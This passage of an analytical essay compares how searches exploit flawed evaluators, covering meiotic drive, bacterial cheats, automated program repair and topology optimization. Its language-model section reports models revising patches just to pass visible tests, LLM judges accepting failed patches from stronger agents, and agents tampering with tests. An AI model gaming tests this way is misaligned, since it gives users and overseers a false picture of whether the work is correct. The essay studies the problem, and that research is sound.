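A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that carriers pass on *t* less often when they mate within their own population. *Mendelian inheritance of t haplotypes in house mouse* cites a small study in which carriers passed on *t* about 81% of the time with partners from other populations, but only 54% with partners from their own. If 54% were typical in the wild, the formula above would predict that about 8% of mice are carriers, close to what the surveys found. However, Carroll and colleagues measured a transmission rate of 88% in males descended from wild Florida mice.

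Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026) report in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* that no genes are known to suppress the driver *t*, though they point to one possible exception. Suppressors would seem likely to evolve, because most of the genome is passed on less when carriers have fewer young. The researchers don't know why some drivers lead to the evolution of suppressors and others don't.

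Suppressors are common in fruit flies. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, studied a driver that kills sperm carrying a certain stretch of repeated DNA. They crossed flies carrying a strong version of the driver with 90 strains from North Carolina. Without suppressors, every offspring would inherit the driver, but 74 of the 88 strains with vulnerable chromosomes reduced its transmission to below 90%. Fewer than 10% of chromosomes in each wild population carry the driver. Males with the driver had 225 offspring on average if they also had one strong suppressor and 104 if they didn't, so a suppressor can spread by benefiting its carriers.

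This works as continuing inspection. Ofria had to notice each new exploit among the digital organisms and patch the test by hand, whereas a fly population can evolve a suppressor without anyone understanding the problem. Some fly populations have many suppressors and no driver, however, so suppressors may not always have evolved in response to it. Such inspection is also slow and incomplete. The *t* haplotype is probably 1.5 to 2 million years old, according to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, and it may also have evolved a way around sperm competition. *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system* reports that carriers are more inclined to leave home, which could take them to places where females mate with fewer males.

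### How common exploitation is in nature

The share of mice that carry *t* shows how far one exploit has spread, but not how often exploits arise. Estimating that would require knowing how many of the mutations that could have produced a driver actually did. Presgraves and colleagues say that biologists have found drive in virtually every major group of complex organisms they have studied closely in the laboratory. But McCormick and Barbash (2026), in *A method to screen for meiotic drive using embryonic markers*, describe well-characterized drivers as quite uncommon and say it is unclear whether drivers are scarce or just hard to detect.

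Biologists have found most drivers by accident, usually because the driver altered something visible. In fruit flies, they have identified more than 20 independent drivers on the sex chromosomes and only one elsewhere. This is partly because a driver on a sex chromosome produces broods mostly of one sex, which is easy to notice. Surveys can miss a driver that is weak or that suppressors have silenced. They can also miss one that every member of the population already carries, because no other version is left for it to displace. Harmless drivers probably spread to the whole population quickly, so the known cases may make drivers look more harmful than they usually are. Deliberate searches are rare. One of them, *A test for meiotic drive in hybrids* (2020), crossed two subspecies of zebra finch and found no strong localized drivers.

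Cheats are also hard to count in bacteria. Many species release siderophores, molecules that bind scarce iron so that cells can absorb it. Neighboring cells can absorb the iron too, so a mutant that stops making siderophores can benefit without using resources to produce them. Such mutants can evolve within days in the laboratory, as *Community composition drives siderophore dynamics in multispecies bacterial communities* (2023) notes. *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron* (2017) found that strains producing little or none of the main siderophore were common in soil and pond water. But counting non-producers would overstate the number of cheats, because a strain that makes no siderophores isn't necessarily a cheat. The usual test is whether it grows poorly alone and outcompetes producers when mixed with them. In *Genetic architecture constrains exploitation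 of siderophore cooperation in the bacterium Burkholderia cenocepacia*, the same non-producing strain beat bacteria that made one siderophore and lost to bacteria that made another.

Experiments with bacteria can also vary the strength of a search while keeping the test the same. *Wider Access to Genotypic Space Facilitates Loss of Cooperation* (2011) describes an experiment with six populations of ordinary bacteria and six of a strain with a higher mutation rate. All twelve grew for 30 days, or about 200 generations, in a medium where iron was hard to obtain. In the populations that mutated faster, cheats appeared earlier, spread more quickly and peaked at a higher share of the population. Neither strain had human priors, and nobody removed cheats from either, so the difference is evidence that search strength is a cause of exploits.

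## Automated program repair

In the experiment with iron-starved bacteria, the strength of the search varied while the test stayed the same. Software researchers can do this too with automated program repair, in which a program searches for a change to faulty code that makes the code pass a set of tests. They can also read a change that passes and decide whether it fixes the fault, so this field has exploit rates with known denominators.

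Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes every supplied test, and overfitting if it passes them all but is still wrong, usually because it fails in situations the tests don't cover. An overfitting patch produced by a blind search counts as a loophole exploit under the definition above.

### How GenProg searches for a fix

Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012), in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, describe GenProg, a genetic algorithm whose candidates are patches. It starts with a faulty program and two groups of tests. The program fails the tests in one group, which expose the fault, and passes those in the other, which stand for everything that should keep working. GenProg then proceeds as follows:

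1. It records which statements each test executes. A statement that only failing tests reach gets a weight of 1, a statement that both groups reach gets 0.1, and a statement that no test reaches gets 0.
2. It creates 40 random patches. For each edit, it picks a statement according to these weights and, with equal probability, deletes it, replaces it or inserts another statement before it. Any new statement is a copy of one from elsewhere in the same program.
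3. It scores each patch by the tests that the patched program passes, with double weight for the tests that originally failed. To save time, it uses only a random tenth of the other tests, and runs the full set on the top scorers.
4. It recombines and mutates patches with high scores to make the next generation.
5. It stops when a patch passes every test, or after ten generations or 12 hours.

GenProg copies existing code, which is a modest use of human knowledge based on the idea that a program often already contains the code needed to repair it. Apart from this, the tests are GenProg's only specification of what the program should do.

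Le Goues and colleagues ran GenProg on 105 defects in eight open-source programs, which had over 10,000 tests in total. GenProg produced patches for 55 of the defects, at an average computing cost of $7.32 each. They compared two patches with the human fixes in detail and left a study of patch quality for later.

### What the patches did

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined all 414 patches reported for GenProg. Only 110 passed the tests. Faults in the scoring code had let the other 304 through. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without signaling an error, whatever image it had produced. The test script for the PHP language was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of PHP. A patch that crashed PHP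 could therefore crash the script that should have reported the failure, and the scoring code accepted the crash as a pass.

Of the 110 plausible patches, only 5 were correct, and they fixed 2 defects. The exploit rate depends on which evaluator and which unit one chooses:

| Evaluator | Wrong patches | Defects with only wrong patches |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring code as it actually ran | 409 of 414 (99%) | 53 of 55 (96%) |
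| Tests with the scoring faults corrected | 105 of 110 (95%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |

Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 plausible patches had the same effect as a single edit that removed functionality, either by deleting code or by making the program leave a section early. Often, the test that triggered the fault was the only one that used the faulty feature, so a patch could pass every test by removing the feature. In libtiff, a safety check was rejecting some valid input. The patches removed the check, which brought back a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code on the machine.

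Qi and colleagues argue that such thin test suites may be good enough for human developers, who understand the program and want to fix it. That supports the human priors explanation, but Le Goues and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 operating-system fixes by people in which 14 to 24% were incorrect. Those programmers presumably knew more about the faults than they could have learned from a test suite, so a fairer comparison gives people and repair programs the same tests, as researchers have done with students.

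Human inspection had also failed to expose the problem, but the inspectors had not been asked to look for it. In an earlier study, programmers answered questions about maintaining code that contained GenProg patches. They were as accurate as with human-written patches and needed less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that most GenProg patches just delete something, which may be why the code was easy to maintain. Qi's team found no indication of whether any of the programmers had thought the patches were wrong.

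Qi and colleagues then corrected the scoring code, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched wrongly. It found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those, it found none. With the simulated creatures, researchers often got the behavior they wanted once they had closed the loophole. With GenProg, closing the loopholes eliminated the exploits but produced no correct repairs, probably because GenProg could rarely construct one. A later tool called SPR could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could construct only 3 of those patches.

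### A tool that can only delete

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that only removes functionality, to see how much GenProg's more elaborate search had contributed. Kali can make a condition always true or false, make a function return early, or delete a statement. It tries these edits in a fixed order on up to 500 suspicious statements, which gives fewer than 1,700 candidates per defect, compared with tens of thousands for GenProg and similar tools.

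Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3. GenProg had found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for 2. AE, a tool that searches systematically instead of evolving its patches, had the same totals as Kali. For two of the three defects that Kali fixed, the developers' own patch also just deleted an "if" statement.

Each of the three tools found only wrong patches for 89% of the defects it plausibly patched (16 of 18 for GenProg and 24 of 27 for each of the others). The numbers are small, and Kali makes the kind of edits that tend to exploit thin tests. Even so, a weak search was enough to produce exploits at this rate, which counts against search strength as the main explanation in this case. GenProg's search was also weaker than it looks. Most defects had only one failing test, which a patch either passed or didn't, so evolution had no small improvements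 to accumulate. RSRepair, which uses the same kinds of edits as GenProg but picks them at random, reportedly found patches in fewer tries.

Kali's wrong patches are still useful because they often point to the exact lines that the developers later changed. A deletion that counts as an exploit when the goal is to repair the program can therefore count as a success when the goal is to locate the fault.

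### Learning from human fixes

If human priors prevent exploits, adding some to an automated search should help prevent them there too. Long and Rinard tried this with a tool called Prophet in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*. They trained it on 777 human-written patches from eight open-source projects. Before using Prophet to repair a program from one of those projects, they excluded that project's patches from the training data.

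Prophet lists suspicious statements, generates candidate patches for them and gives each candidate a score:

score = (1 − β)^*r* × e^*w*

Here *r* is the statement's position in the list of suspects, and β is a constant that sets how quickly the score falls further down the list. Prophet calculates *w* by adding up the weights of the features that the patch has, out of 3,515 possible ones. For example, checking a value that a nearby function call uses raises *w*, while changing a variable that nearby code also changes lowers it. Training chooses the weights that make the human patches as probable as possible among all the candidates. Prophet tests the candidates in order of score.

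Prophet found a correct patch for a fault involving PHP's isset function, which checks whether a value exists. When a program uses isset to check for the 1,000th character of a shorter string, it should only return false, but PHP could also issue an error message. The correct patch, which is identical to the developers' own, puts a condition on the line that issues the message. Another candidate leaves the function before it has recorded its result. Both pass all 6,957 tests, because the test that exposes the fault doesn't check that result. Prophet ranked the correct patch higher because its model heavily penalizes a "return" statement placed just before an assignment.

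Long and Rinard also searched the same candidates in other orders, using the same tests. They used 69 of GenProg's 105 defects because the other 36 had turned out to be deliberate changes to what a program did. The candidates included a correct patch for 19 of the 69.

| Order in which the tool tested candidates | Defects for which the first plausible patch was correct |
|---|---|
| Random (one run) | 7 |
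| Most suspicious statements first | 8 |
| Hand-written rules (SPR) | 11 |
| Model learned from human patches (Prophet) | 15 |

This is unusually clean evidence for human priors, because only the ordering changed. The prior also worked against Prophet in one case. One of the 36 deliberate changes removed support for two-digit years, and GenProg and Kali both reproduced it by deleting the right block of code. Prophet could have done the same, but it ranked that patch low because people rarely fix faults just by removing code.

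Prophet still produced many exploits. It found a plausible patch for 39 of the 69 defects, and the first plausible patch was wrong for 24 of those (62%). Test quality also seems to matter. The first plausible patch was wrong for 7 of 17 defects (41%) in PHP, which has more than ten times as many tests as any other program in the set, and for 17 of 22 (77%) in the other programs.

### When a wider search fixes less

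If a tool can't construct the right patch, the obvious remedy is to let it construct more kinds of patches. Long and Rinard (2016) tested this in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* by running SPR and Prophet in 16 configurations. They let the tools change the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 most suspicious statements, with or without more complex conditions, and with or without more complex replacement values.

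Correct patches were scarce. For 45 of the 69 defects, no configuration's search space contained one. For 15 of the other 24, none contained more than one, and the maximum for any defect was four. Wrong patches that passed the tests were far more common. In 12 hours, the tools typically found hundreds of patches per defect that passed the tests, and sometimes a thousand, but only tens for PHP, which had stronger tests.

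The widest configuration had about 12 times as many candidates as the standard one, and it raised the number of defects with a correct patch in the search space from 19 to 24. But the number for which Prophet found the correct patch first fell from 15 to 6. Of the other 18 defects, Prophet found an overfitting patch first for 11 and ran out of time on 7. Among defects for which it found any plausible patch, the share where the first one was wrong rose from 7 of 22 (32%) to 11 of 17 (65%).

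Iyengar's proof that extra tries don't change the exploit share assumes that every try comes from the same source. A wider search space changes the source. In the model above, widening the search raised *e* more than *c*, so the exploit share went up even though the tests were no weaker. Some of the lost repairs are due to the time limit rather than exploits. Prophet's learned prior didn't make up for the wider search. In the widest configuration, Prophet found the correct patch first for 6 defects, while SPR, which uses hand-written rules, did so for 7.

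### Language models

Language models have learned from far more human code than Prophet did. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, tested two of them on 449 issues from open-source Python projects. For each issue, one system used the model to write a patch, and another used it to write a test from the issue's description. Ahmed and colleagues then ran the patches that passed this visible test on hidden tests from the project's developers. The hidden tests rejected 50 of 229 patches (21.8%) with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 (33.0%) with GPT-4o.

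The models did not write these first patches to fit the visible test, so most of the failures are probably plain errors that a weak or mistaken test let through. The next stage gave the models more opportunity to exploit the test, because when a patch failed it, the model could see both the patch and the test and revise either, for up to 15 rounds. Each model produced 22 more patches that passed the visible test, but 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests. This raised the overall share of passing patches that failed the hidden tests to 25.5% for Claude (64 of 251) and 35.9% for GPT-4o (71 of 198).

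Some of the revised patches were clearly made to pass the test rather than fix the issue. In one, the model handled a quotation-mark problem by calling a text-replacement function three times, just to produce the output the test required. But issues that a model fails at first are likely to be harder, which would raise the error rate even if the model ignored the test. When Ahmed and colleagues hid the visible test from Claude during revision, 13 of 18 newly passing patches were still wrong. When they also withheld the other supporting information, 8 of 14 were wrong. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that seeing the test was not the main cause of the errors.

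A comparison on Java programs also favors language models. Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, used plausible patches from ten older repair tools and from RepairLLaMA, a language model trained further for repair. The table puts their figures next to the others:

| Repair system | Plausible patches counted | Wrong | Main check |
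|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 110 patches | 95% | Researchers' analysis and new tests |
| Ten older tools, Java | 819 patches | 84% | Human fixes, extra tests and reading |
| RepairLLaMA, Java | 170 patches | 63% | Human fixes and reading |
| Prophet | First patch for each of 39 defects | 62% | Reading |
| GPT-4o, before revision | 176 patches | 33% | Hidden tests |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before revision | 229 patches | 22% | Hidden tests |

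The rates fall as the systems draw on more human code, which is what the human priors explanation predicts. But the rows also differ in their bugs, their visible tests and the way researchers judged correctness, so it is unclear from the table how much of the fall is due to priors. The two Java rows are the most alike, but the older tools patched 92 bugs and RepairLLaMA patched only 50, and those 50 may have been easier.

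Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are also old models by now, and hidden tests are a less reliable check on newer ones than they seem. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two newer models to look for hidden tests that require details the task never mentions. The models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the widely used benchmark from which Ahmed and colleagues took their issues. The 30 best repair systems solved an average of 88% of the other tasks but only 31% of the flagged ones. When Aggarwal and Hu relaxed the tests, 61% of 2,186 patches that had failed on flagged tasks passed, so many patches that count as wrong may be correct.

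Hidden tests also miss errors. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches by a GPT-4-based agent, which found that 12.75% were incorrect but had passed the benchmark's tests. Another analysis, of three later systems, found that on average 7.8% of plausible patches were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests and examined 100 agent patches that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. Of these, 47 had faulty logic, and 35 fixed the main case but missed unusual ones. Most of these look like plain errors, unlike the cases in which agents tamper with the tests.

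### Can anyone filter out the wrong patches?

In *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair*, Al-Bataineh (2026) argues that overfitting is unavoidable when tests are the only definition of correct behavior. Tests cover only part of what a program should do, and no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct in every case. This rules out a perfect filter for all programs, but it gives little indication of how often overfitting happens. The rates above range from 8% to 99%, so better tests and inspection could still reduce overfitting a lot.

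Several research groups have built detectors that try to recognize overfitting patches. Some analyze the text of the code, some run extra tests, and some learn from labeled examples. Williams and colleagues tried six of them on the Java patches but left one out of the comparison because it crashed too often. On the patches from the older tools, a detector based on a language model rejected 87% of the overfitting patches, but also 55% of the correct ones. Of the patches it kept, 60% were wrong, compared with 84% before filtering. A detector that ran extra tests rejected 35% of the overfitting patches and 8% of the correct ones.

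Williams and colleagues also asked whether detectors save developers any work compared with reading patches in random order. If *K* of *N* patches are correct, the chance of finding at least one correct patch among *n* random picks is

1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For one bug with four correct patches and six wrong ones, five picks give a 98% chance. The detectors did little better on this bug. Four of them left a developer with 3, 5, 6 and 7 patches to read in the worst case, and the fifth had thrown out every correct patch.

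For 71 to 96% of 45 bugs, depending on the detector, picking patches at random with a 95% chance of finding a correct one required no more reading than using the detector. This range makes random picking look better than it is, partly because every patch was correct for 16 of the bugs, so no detector could have beaten a random choice. Without those bugs, the range is 55 to 93%. The comparison also leaves out 47 bugs for which the older tools had produced only wrong patches. A detector that rejected all of those patches would save a developer from reading them, which random picking would not. The comparison also assumes that the developer recognizes a correct patch on reading it.

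Newer language models can also inspect patches, but they may be less effective against stronger agents. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), three models, including GPT-6 Sol, judged patches from 35 agents on SWE-bench Verified. After adjustment for the task, the rate at which the judges accepted patches that had failed the tests was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the better half of the agents than for the worse half. Stronger agents may make mistakes that are harder to spot, or the judges may sometimes have been right and the tests wrong, since Aggarwal and Hu found many tests to be too demanding. The judges also accepted failed patches more often on issues that few other agents had solved, which fits both explanations because such issues may be very hard or badly tested.

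## Programmers and repair tools given the same tests

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues compared GenProg with students who had the same tests. They used homework from an introductory programming course and judged the results with held-out tests.

### The homework experiment

The course, at the University of California, Davis, had about 200 students. Its six assignments called for short C programs, such as one that finds the smallest of four numbers and one that counts syllables. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Students could submit a program as often as they liked before the deadline. Each time, a grading system ran it on the instructor's tests and showed the student how many it had passed, but not which ones or what they contained. The grade depended on how many tests the last submission passed.

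Smith and colleagues collected 998 faulty submissions and treated each student's final submission as that student's own fix. For each assignment, the instructor had written six to nine tests from the requirements. The researchers made a second set of six to ten with KLEE, a tool that analyzes code to find inputs that exercise as many branches as possible. They ran KLEE on the instructor's solution and added tests by hand where it missed a branch.

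In the main comparison, students and tools worked with the instructor's tests, and Smith and colleagues held out the generated ones. Of the faulty programs, 778 passed at least one of the instructor's tests and failed at least one. The researchers tried to repair these with GenProg and with TrpAutoRepair, another name for the random-search tool RSRepair. Each tool made 20 attempts per program with the full set of instructor's tests and 60 with smaller samples of it. The researchers also ran AE, which searches systematically.

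| Tool | Programs with a plausible patch | Held-out tests that the median patch passed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 59.9% | 75.0% | 68.7% |
| TrpAutoRepair | 57.1% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| AE | 35.7% | 50.0% | 64.2% |

The last two columns give shares of tests, not exploit rates, but they imply a minimum exploit rate. If the median patch failed some held-out tests, at least half of the patches did. Overfitting patches from a blind search count as exploits, so at least 50% of every tool's plausible patches were exploits.

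The students' final programs often failed held-out tests too, and Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them and either tool's patches. The paper is inconsistent about the averages. Its text says the students' programs had a higher mean and median than the patches from GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, but the graph's caption says the students had the highest median and GenProg the highest mean.

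The caption is probably left over from a technical report by Smith and colleagues, which had the same title and an almost identical caption but was based on 956 faulty programs. GenProg's mean in that report was 83.5%, significantly higher than the students', though the effect size was negligible. In the conference paper, GenProg's mean fell to 68.7%, while TrpAutoRepair's rose from 65% to 72.1%. The conference paper had only 16 more programs for the tools to repair, far too few to explain these changes, so the researchers presumably reran the tools or calculated the averages differently. The ranking is too unstable to show whether people or tools overfit less.

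Similar averages could also come from very different exploit rates. Suppose that every patch from a tool passes 75% of the held-out tests, while three-quarters of the students' programs pass all of them and the rest pass none. Both average 75%, but all of the tool's patches overfit and only a quarter of the students' programs do. The students' results did vary significantly more than the tools', so a smaller share of the students' programs may have overfitted.

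The choice of tests made a clearer difference than whether programmers or tools did the repairing. When the tools used the generated tests and the researchers held out the instructor's, the patches did much worse on the held-out tests. Part of that drop may be only because the instructor's tests were harder to pass. But patches also did worse when the tools had only a sample of the instructor's tests, even though the held-out tests stayed the same. Smith and colleagues also let several GenProg patches for the same program vote on each answer. This didn't help when the patches were made using the instructor's tests, apparently because they were too similar.

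### A wrong median

One assignment asked for the median, or middle value, of three numbers. Call them *x*, *y* and *z*, in the order in which the program receives them. One student's program handled every case except *y* < *z* < *x*, for which it had no instruction to return anything. GenProg tried to repair it using the six generated tests, and one of its patches produced a program that works like this:

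1. Return *x* if it equals *y* or *z*, or if *z* < *x* < *y*.
2. Otherwise, return *z* if *y* < *x*.
3. Otherwise, check *y* and then *z* as the student's program did.

Step 2 repairs the missing case, but it also applies to two others in which *z* is not the median. The table lists the six possible orders of three different numbers, using the instructor's tests as examples. The correct answer is 6 in every case.

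| Input | Do the generated tests include this order? | Student's faulty program | GenProg's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 8 | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 8, 6 | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| 8, 2, 6 | Yes | No answer | 6 |
| 6, 8, 2 | No | 6 | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | No | 6 | **8** |
| 8, 6, 2 | No | 6 | **2** |

The patch passes all six generated tests, yet it gets more of these orders wrong than the program it was meant to repair. Only three of the generated tests use three different numbers. The other three are (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). KLEE only needs inputs that reach each branch of the instructor's solution, and an input with a repeated number can often do that. In the patched program, those three inputs meet the equality check in step 1 and never reach step 2. The only generated test in which *y* is smaller than *x* is (2, 0, 1), where *z* happens to be the median.

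The student's equality checks return the right answer, although Smith and colleagues call them incorrect. When two of three numbers are equal, that number is the median. However, the checks helped hide the fault in the patch.

In another run, with the same tests but a different random seed, GenProg added an instruction to return *z* if nothing else applied, which made the program correct for every input. Both patches passed the tests, so whether a run ended in an exploit or a repair depended on chance.

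The student rewrote most of the logic, replacing the separate equality checks with comparisons that allow for ties and adding the missing case. The result is also correct for every input. However, the student was working toward the instructor's tests, which include all six orders and would have rejected GenProg's bad patch. The example therefore shows how a gap in the tests lets an exploit through, but it is weak evidence that people are better at avoiding exploits.

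### How fair was the comparison?

The students and the tools were given the same tests but different information. Only the students could read the requirements. The tools could only run the tests, but they could use each result to locate the fault, while students saw only a total. Because the students couldn't see the tests, they could hardly have written programs that recognized the test inputs and returned stored answers.

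Students could still have raised their scores by trial and error, changing something, resubmitting and keeping the change if the total went up. That would be a slow, small-scale version of simulated evolution. Smith and colleagues remark that beginners' strategies range from structured reasoning to random search. But held-out tests can't distinguish a student who tinkered until the score rose from one who misread the assignment, because both end up with a program that passes the visible tests and fails others.

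An experiment with language models suggests that hiding the tests doesn't prevent this outcome. In one condition of the study by Ahmed and colleagues, also published as *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), the model learned only whether its patch had passed, much as the students did. Of GPT-4o's 16 newly passing patches in that condition, 11 failed the hidden tests, compared with 13 of 22 when it could read the visible test and other supporting information. The samples are small, but the results fit the earlier one for Claude.

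Some features of the homework study favor the tools. The researchers judged a tool only on patches that passed all the tests it was given, but they counted students' final submissions as fixes even though some were still faulty. The students were also beginners, who presumably had less sense of which cases a program must handle. Other features favor the students, such as programs short enough for one person to keep entirely in mind.

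The sample also has fewer independent cases than its size suggests. One assignment produced 226 faulty versions from a class of about 200, so some students must have contributed more than one, each paired with that student's same final program. Because the cases overlap so much and the results are so noisy, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that beginners and tools overfit equally often.

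### How often professionals get fixes wrong

Professional programmers know more than first-year students, and colleagues often review their work. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for faults found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. That range is probably the source of the survey figure mentioned earlier. Among fixes for concurrency faults, which arise when several parts of a program run at the same time, 39% were incorrect.

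Yin and colleagues attribute many of the errors to a lack of knowledge. Developers who had never worked on the files involved made 27% of the incorrect fixes. This fits the idea that human priors protect against bad solutions, but the evidence would be stronger if we also knew what share of the correct fixes these developers made.

These rates are not directly comparable with the 95% of GenProg's plausible patches that were wrong, because the human fixes had reached users, usually after some review, while GenProg's patches had only passed tests. Under the model from the first section, if review had caught half of the wrong fixes and none of the correct ones, an error rate of 20% after release would mean that 33% had been wrong before review. That is still far below GenProg's rate, so review would have to catch far more than half of the wrong fixes to account for the whole gap.

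In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) compared changes by people and AI agents that popular open-source projects had accepted up to June 2025. They looked for later changes that specifically corrected the earlier ones within 30 days. A language model judged most of the candidates, and people checked a sample of its decisions. The study found such a correction for 74 of 2,012 changes by agents (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 by people (2.34%). Within the same projects, the odds of a correction were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

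These rates are much lower than Yin's, partly because the denominator includes new features and other changes as well as fixes. Thirty days is also a short time to discover a fault. The difference between agents and people could come from how often humans reviewed their changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' proposed changes had no recorded human review. Agents may also have been given different kinds of work.

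### Maintainers judge both

Tests and later corrections both miss things that an experienced reviewer would notice. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by AI models and 47 by people for three Python projects. Of the AI patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches were by AI models.

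*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey of how willing reviewers would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation, given that it had passed automated checks. For changes that reorganize code without altering its behavior, 146 respondents rated their willingness lower when the author was an AI, and only 21 rated it higher.

The maintainers in METR's study accepted 68% of the human patches and roughly a third to a half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. The projects had already accepted all the human patches, so the 32% rejection rate partly reflects disagreement between reviewers. METR adjusted for this by dividing the AI acceptance rates by 68%, and still found that maintainers would not have accepted about half of the test-passing AI patches.

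| Study | What counted as a failure | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | A fix that was incorrect and affected users | 15–24% of sampled fixes | |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | An accepted change that needed a correction within 30 days | 2.3% of 4,063 changes | 3.7% of 2,012 changes |
| METR | A patch that maintainers would not accept as it stood | 32% of 47 patches | About half to two-thirds of 265 test-passing patches |

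METR warns against reading its figures as an equal comparison between people and AI. Human developers usually revise their work after feedback, while the models had a single attempt. The reviewers may also have recognized some of the human patches. The models came out in 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made AI patches easier to accept.

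The number of rejected patches is also a poor measure of how many exploited the tests. Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or didn't meet the project's style standards. A clumsy patch that solves the problem isn't an exploit, because it does what the tests were meant to check.

### Why a wrong fix is not yet an exploit

Even a fix that fails to solve the problem may be an honest mistake. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, examined 26 faulty security fixes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They selected fixes that public records described as incomplete or incorrect, so they give no error rate. They do cite an earlier finding that 12% of security fixes are incomplete.

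Some of the 26 were simple mistakes. One developer meant to clear two pieces of memory but cleared the same one twice, so the other could leak data until someone corrected the mistake more than four years later. In another case, developers repaired a fault in several file systems but overlooked one with the same problem. Most of the faulty fixes were found after 50 to 200 days, so the 30-day window used by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues would have missed them.

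Other developers focused on a crash and misunderstood its cause. One tried to stop the kernel from using an invalid pointer, but the correct fix was to add locking, which keeps different parts of a program from interfering with each other. This is the human error most like an overfitting patch, because the developers based their repair on the visible symptom. But Liu and colleagues describe them as misled, which is different from knowingly settling for a patch that hides the symptom.

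GenProg's wrong patches count as exploits only by convention. If the same convention applied to people, every wrong fix that passed its tests would be an exploit, including the mistake with the memory. If exploits had to be deliberate, GenProg would have none. Under either definition, the human error rates above don't measure how often people exploit tests.

A more direct experiment could give some programmers a written specification and others the same specification plus the visible tests, then judge everyone's code on held-out tests. If the programmers who saw the visible tests did worse, seeing those tests would have drawn them away from the program's purpose. Paying a bonus for each visible test passed would show whether a stronger incentive to pass them makes the effect larger.

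## Topology optimization of structures

Topology optimization, a method for designing stiff and light parts, has a loophole that can be worked out in advance with simple arithmetic, unlike the gaps in software tests that repair tools exploit, which are hard to predict. Engineers have studied the loophole since the 1990s and know several ways to close it, each with a drawback.

### How the method works

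Suppose an engineer needs a bracket that fits a certain space and carries a known load, but has only enough metal to fill half the space. Topology optimization finds where to put the metal so that the bracket deforms as little as possible. It can vary the number and shape of the holes as well as the outline.

The evaluator is a finite-element model. It divides the space into small pieces called elements, often squares or cubes, which join at points called nodes. The program calculates how far each node moves under the load, and estimates the movement inside an element from the movement of its nodes. To do this, it solves

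*K* *u* = *f*

where *f* lists the forces on the nodes, *u* lists their movements, and *K* is a matrix that combines the stiffness of all the elements. The usual score is the compliance:

*C* = *f* · *u*

Compliance is the force on each node times the distance the node moves in the direction of the force, summed over all nodes. A stiff part has low compliance.

Each element should end up either solid or empty, but large problems of this all-or-nothing kind often defeat the available methods, as Sigmund and Petersson explain in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (1998). The density method therefore lets each element have any density ρ between 0 and 1, and sets its stiffness to

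*E* = ρ^*p* × *E*₀

where *E*₀ is the stiffness of solid material. If *p* is 1, an element of half density has half the stiffness, and the result describes a sheet of varying thickness. If *p* is 3, the same element has only one eighth of the stiffness, so intermediate densities are a poor use of material and the design moves toward solid and empty elements. Papadopoulos (2025), in *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem*, calls 3 a typical "magic" choice.

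The program then works in a loop:

1. It usually starts with the same density everywhere.
2. It solves the equations and calculates the compliance.
3. For each element, it calculates how much the compliance would change if the density rose slightly. This number is the element's sensitivity.
4. It moves material from elements where it does little good to elements where it does more, while keeping the total within the limit.
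5. It goes back to step 2 until the design stops changing or the rounds run out.

The program uses the sensitivities to calculate which way to change every element at once, so it needs far fewer candidates than a genetic algorithm like Thompson's. In *An open source Python code for three-dimensional topology optimization in single precision*, Pedrini, Andrade and Ferro (2026) ran each design for 300 rounds, even when it had 33.5 million elements.

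### Why checkerboards score well

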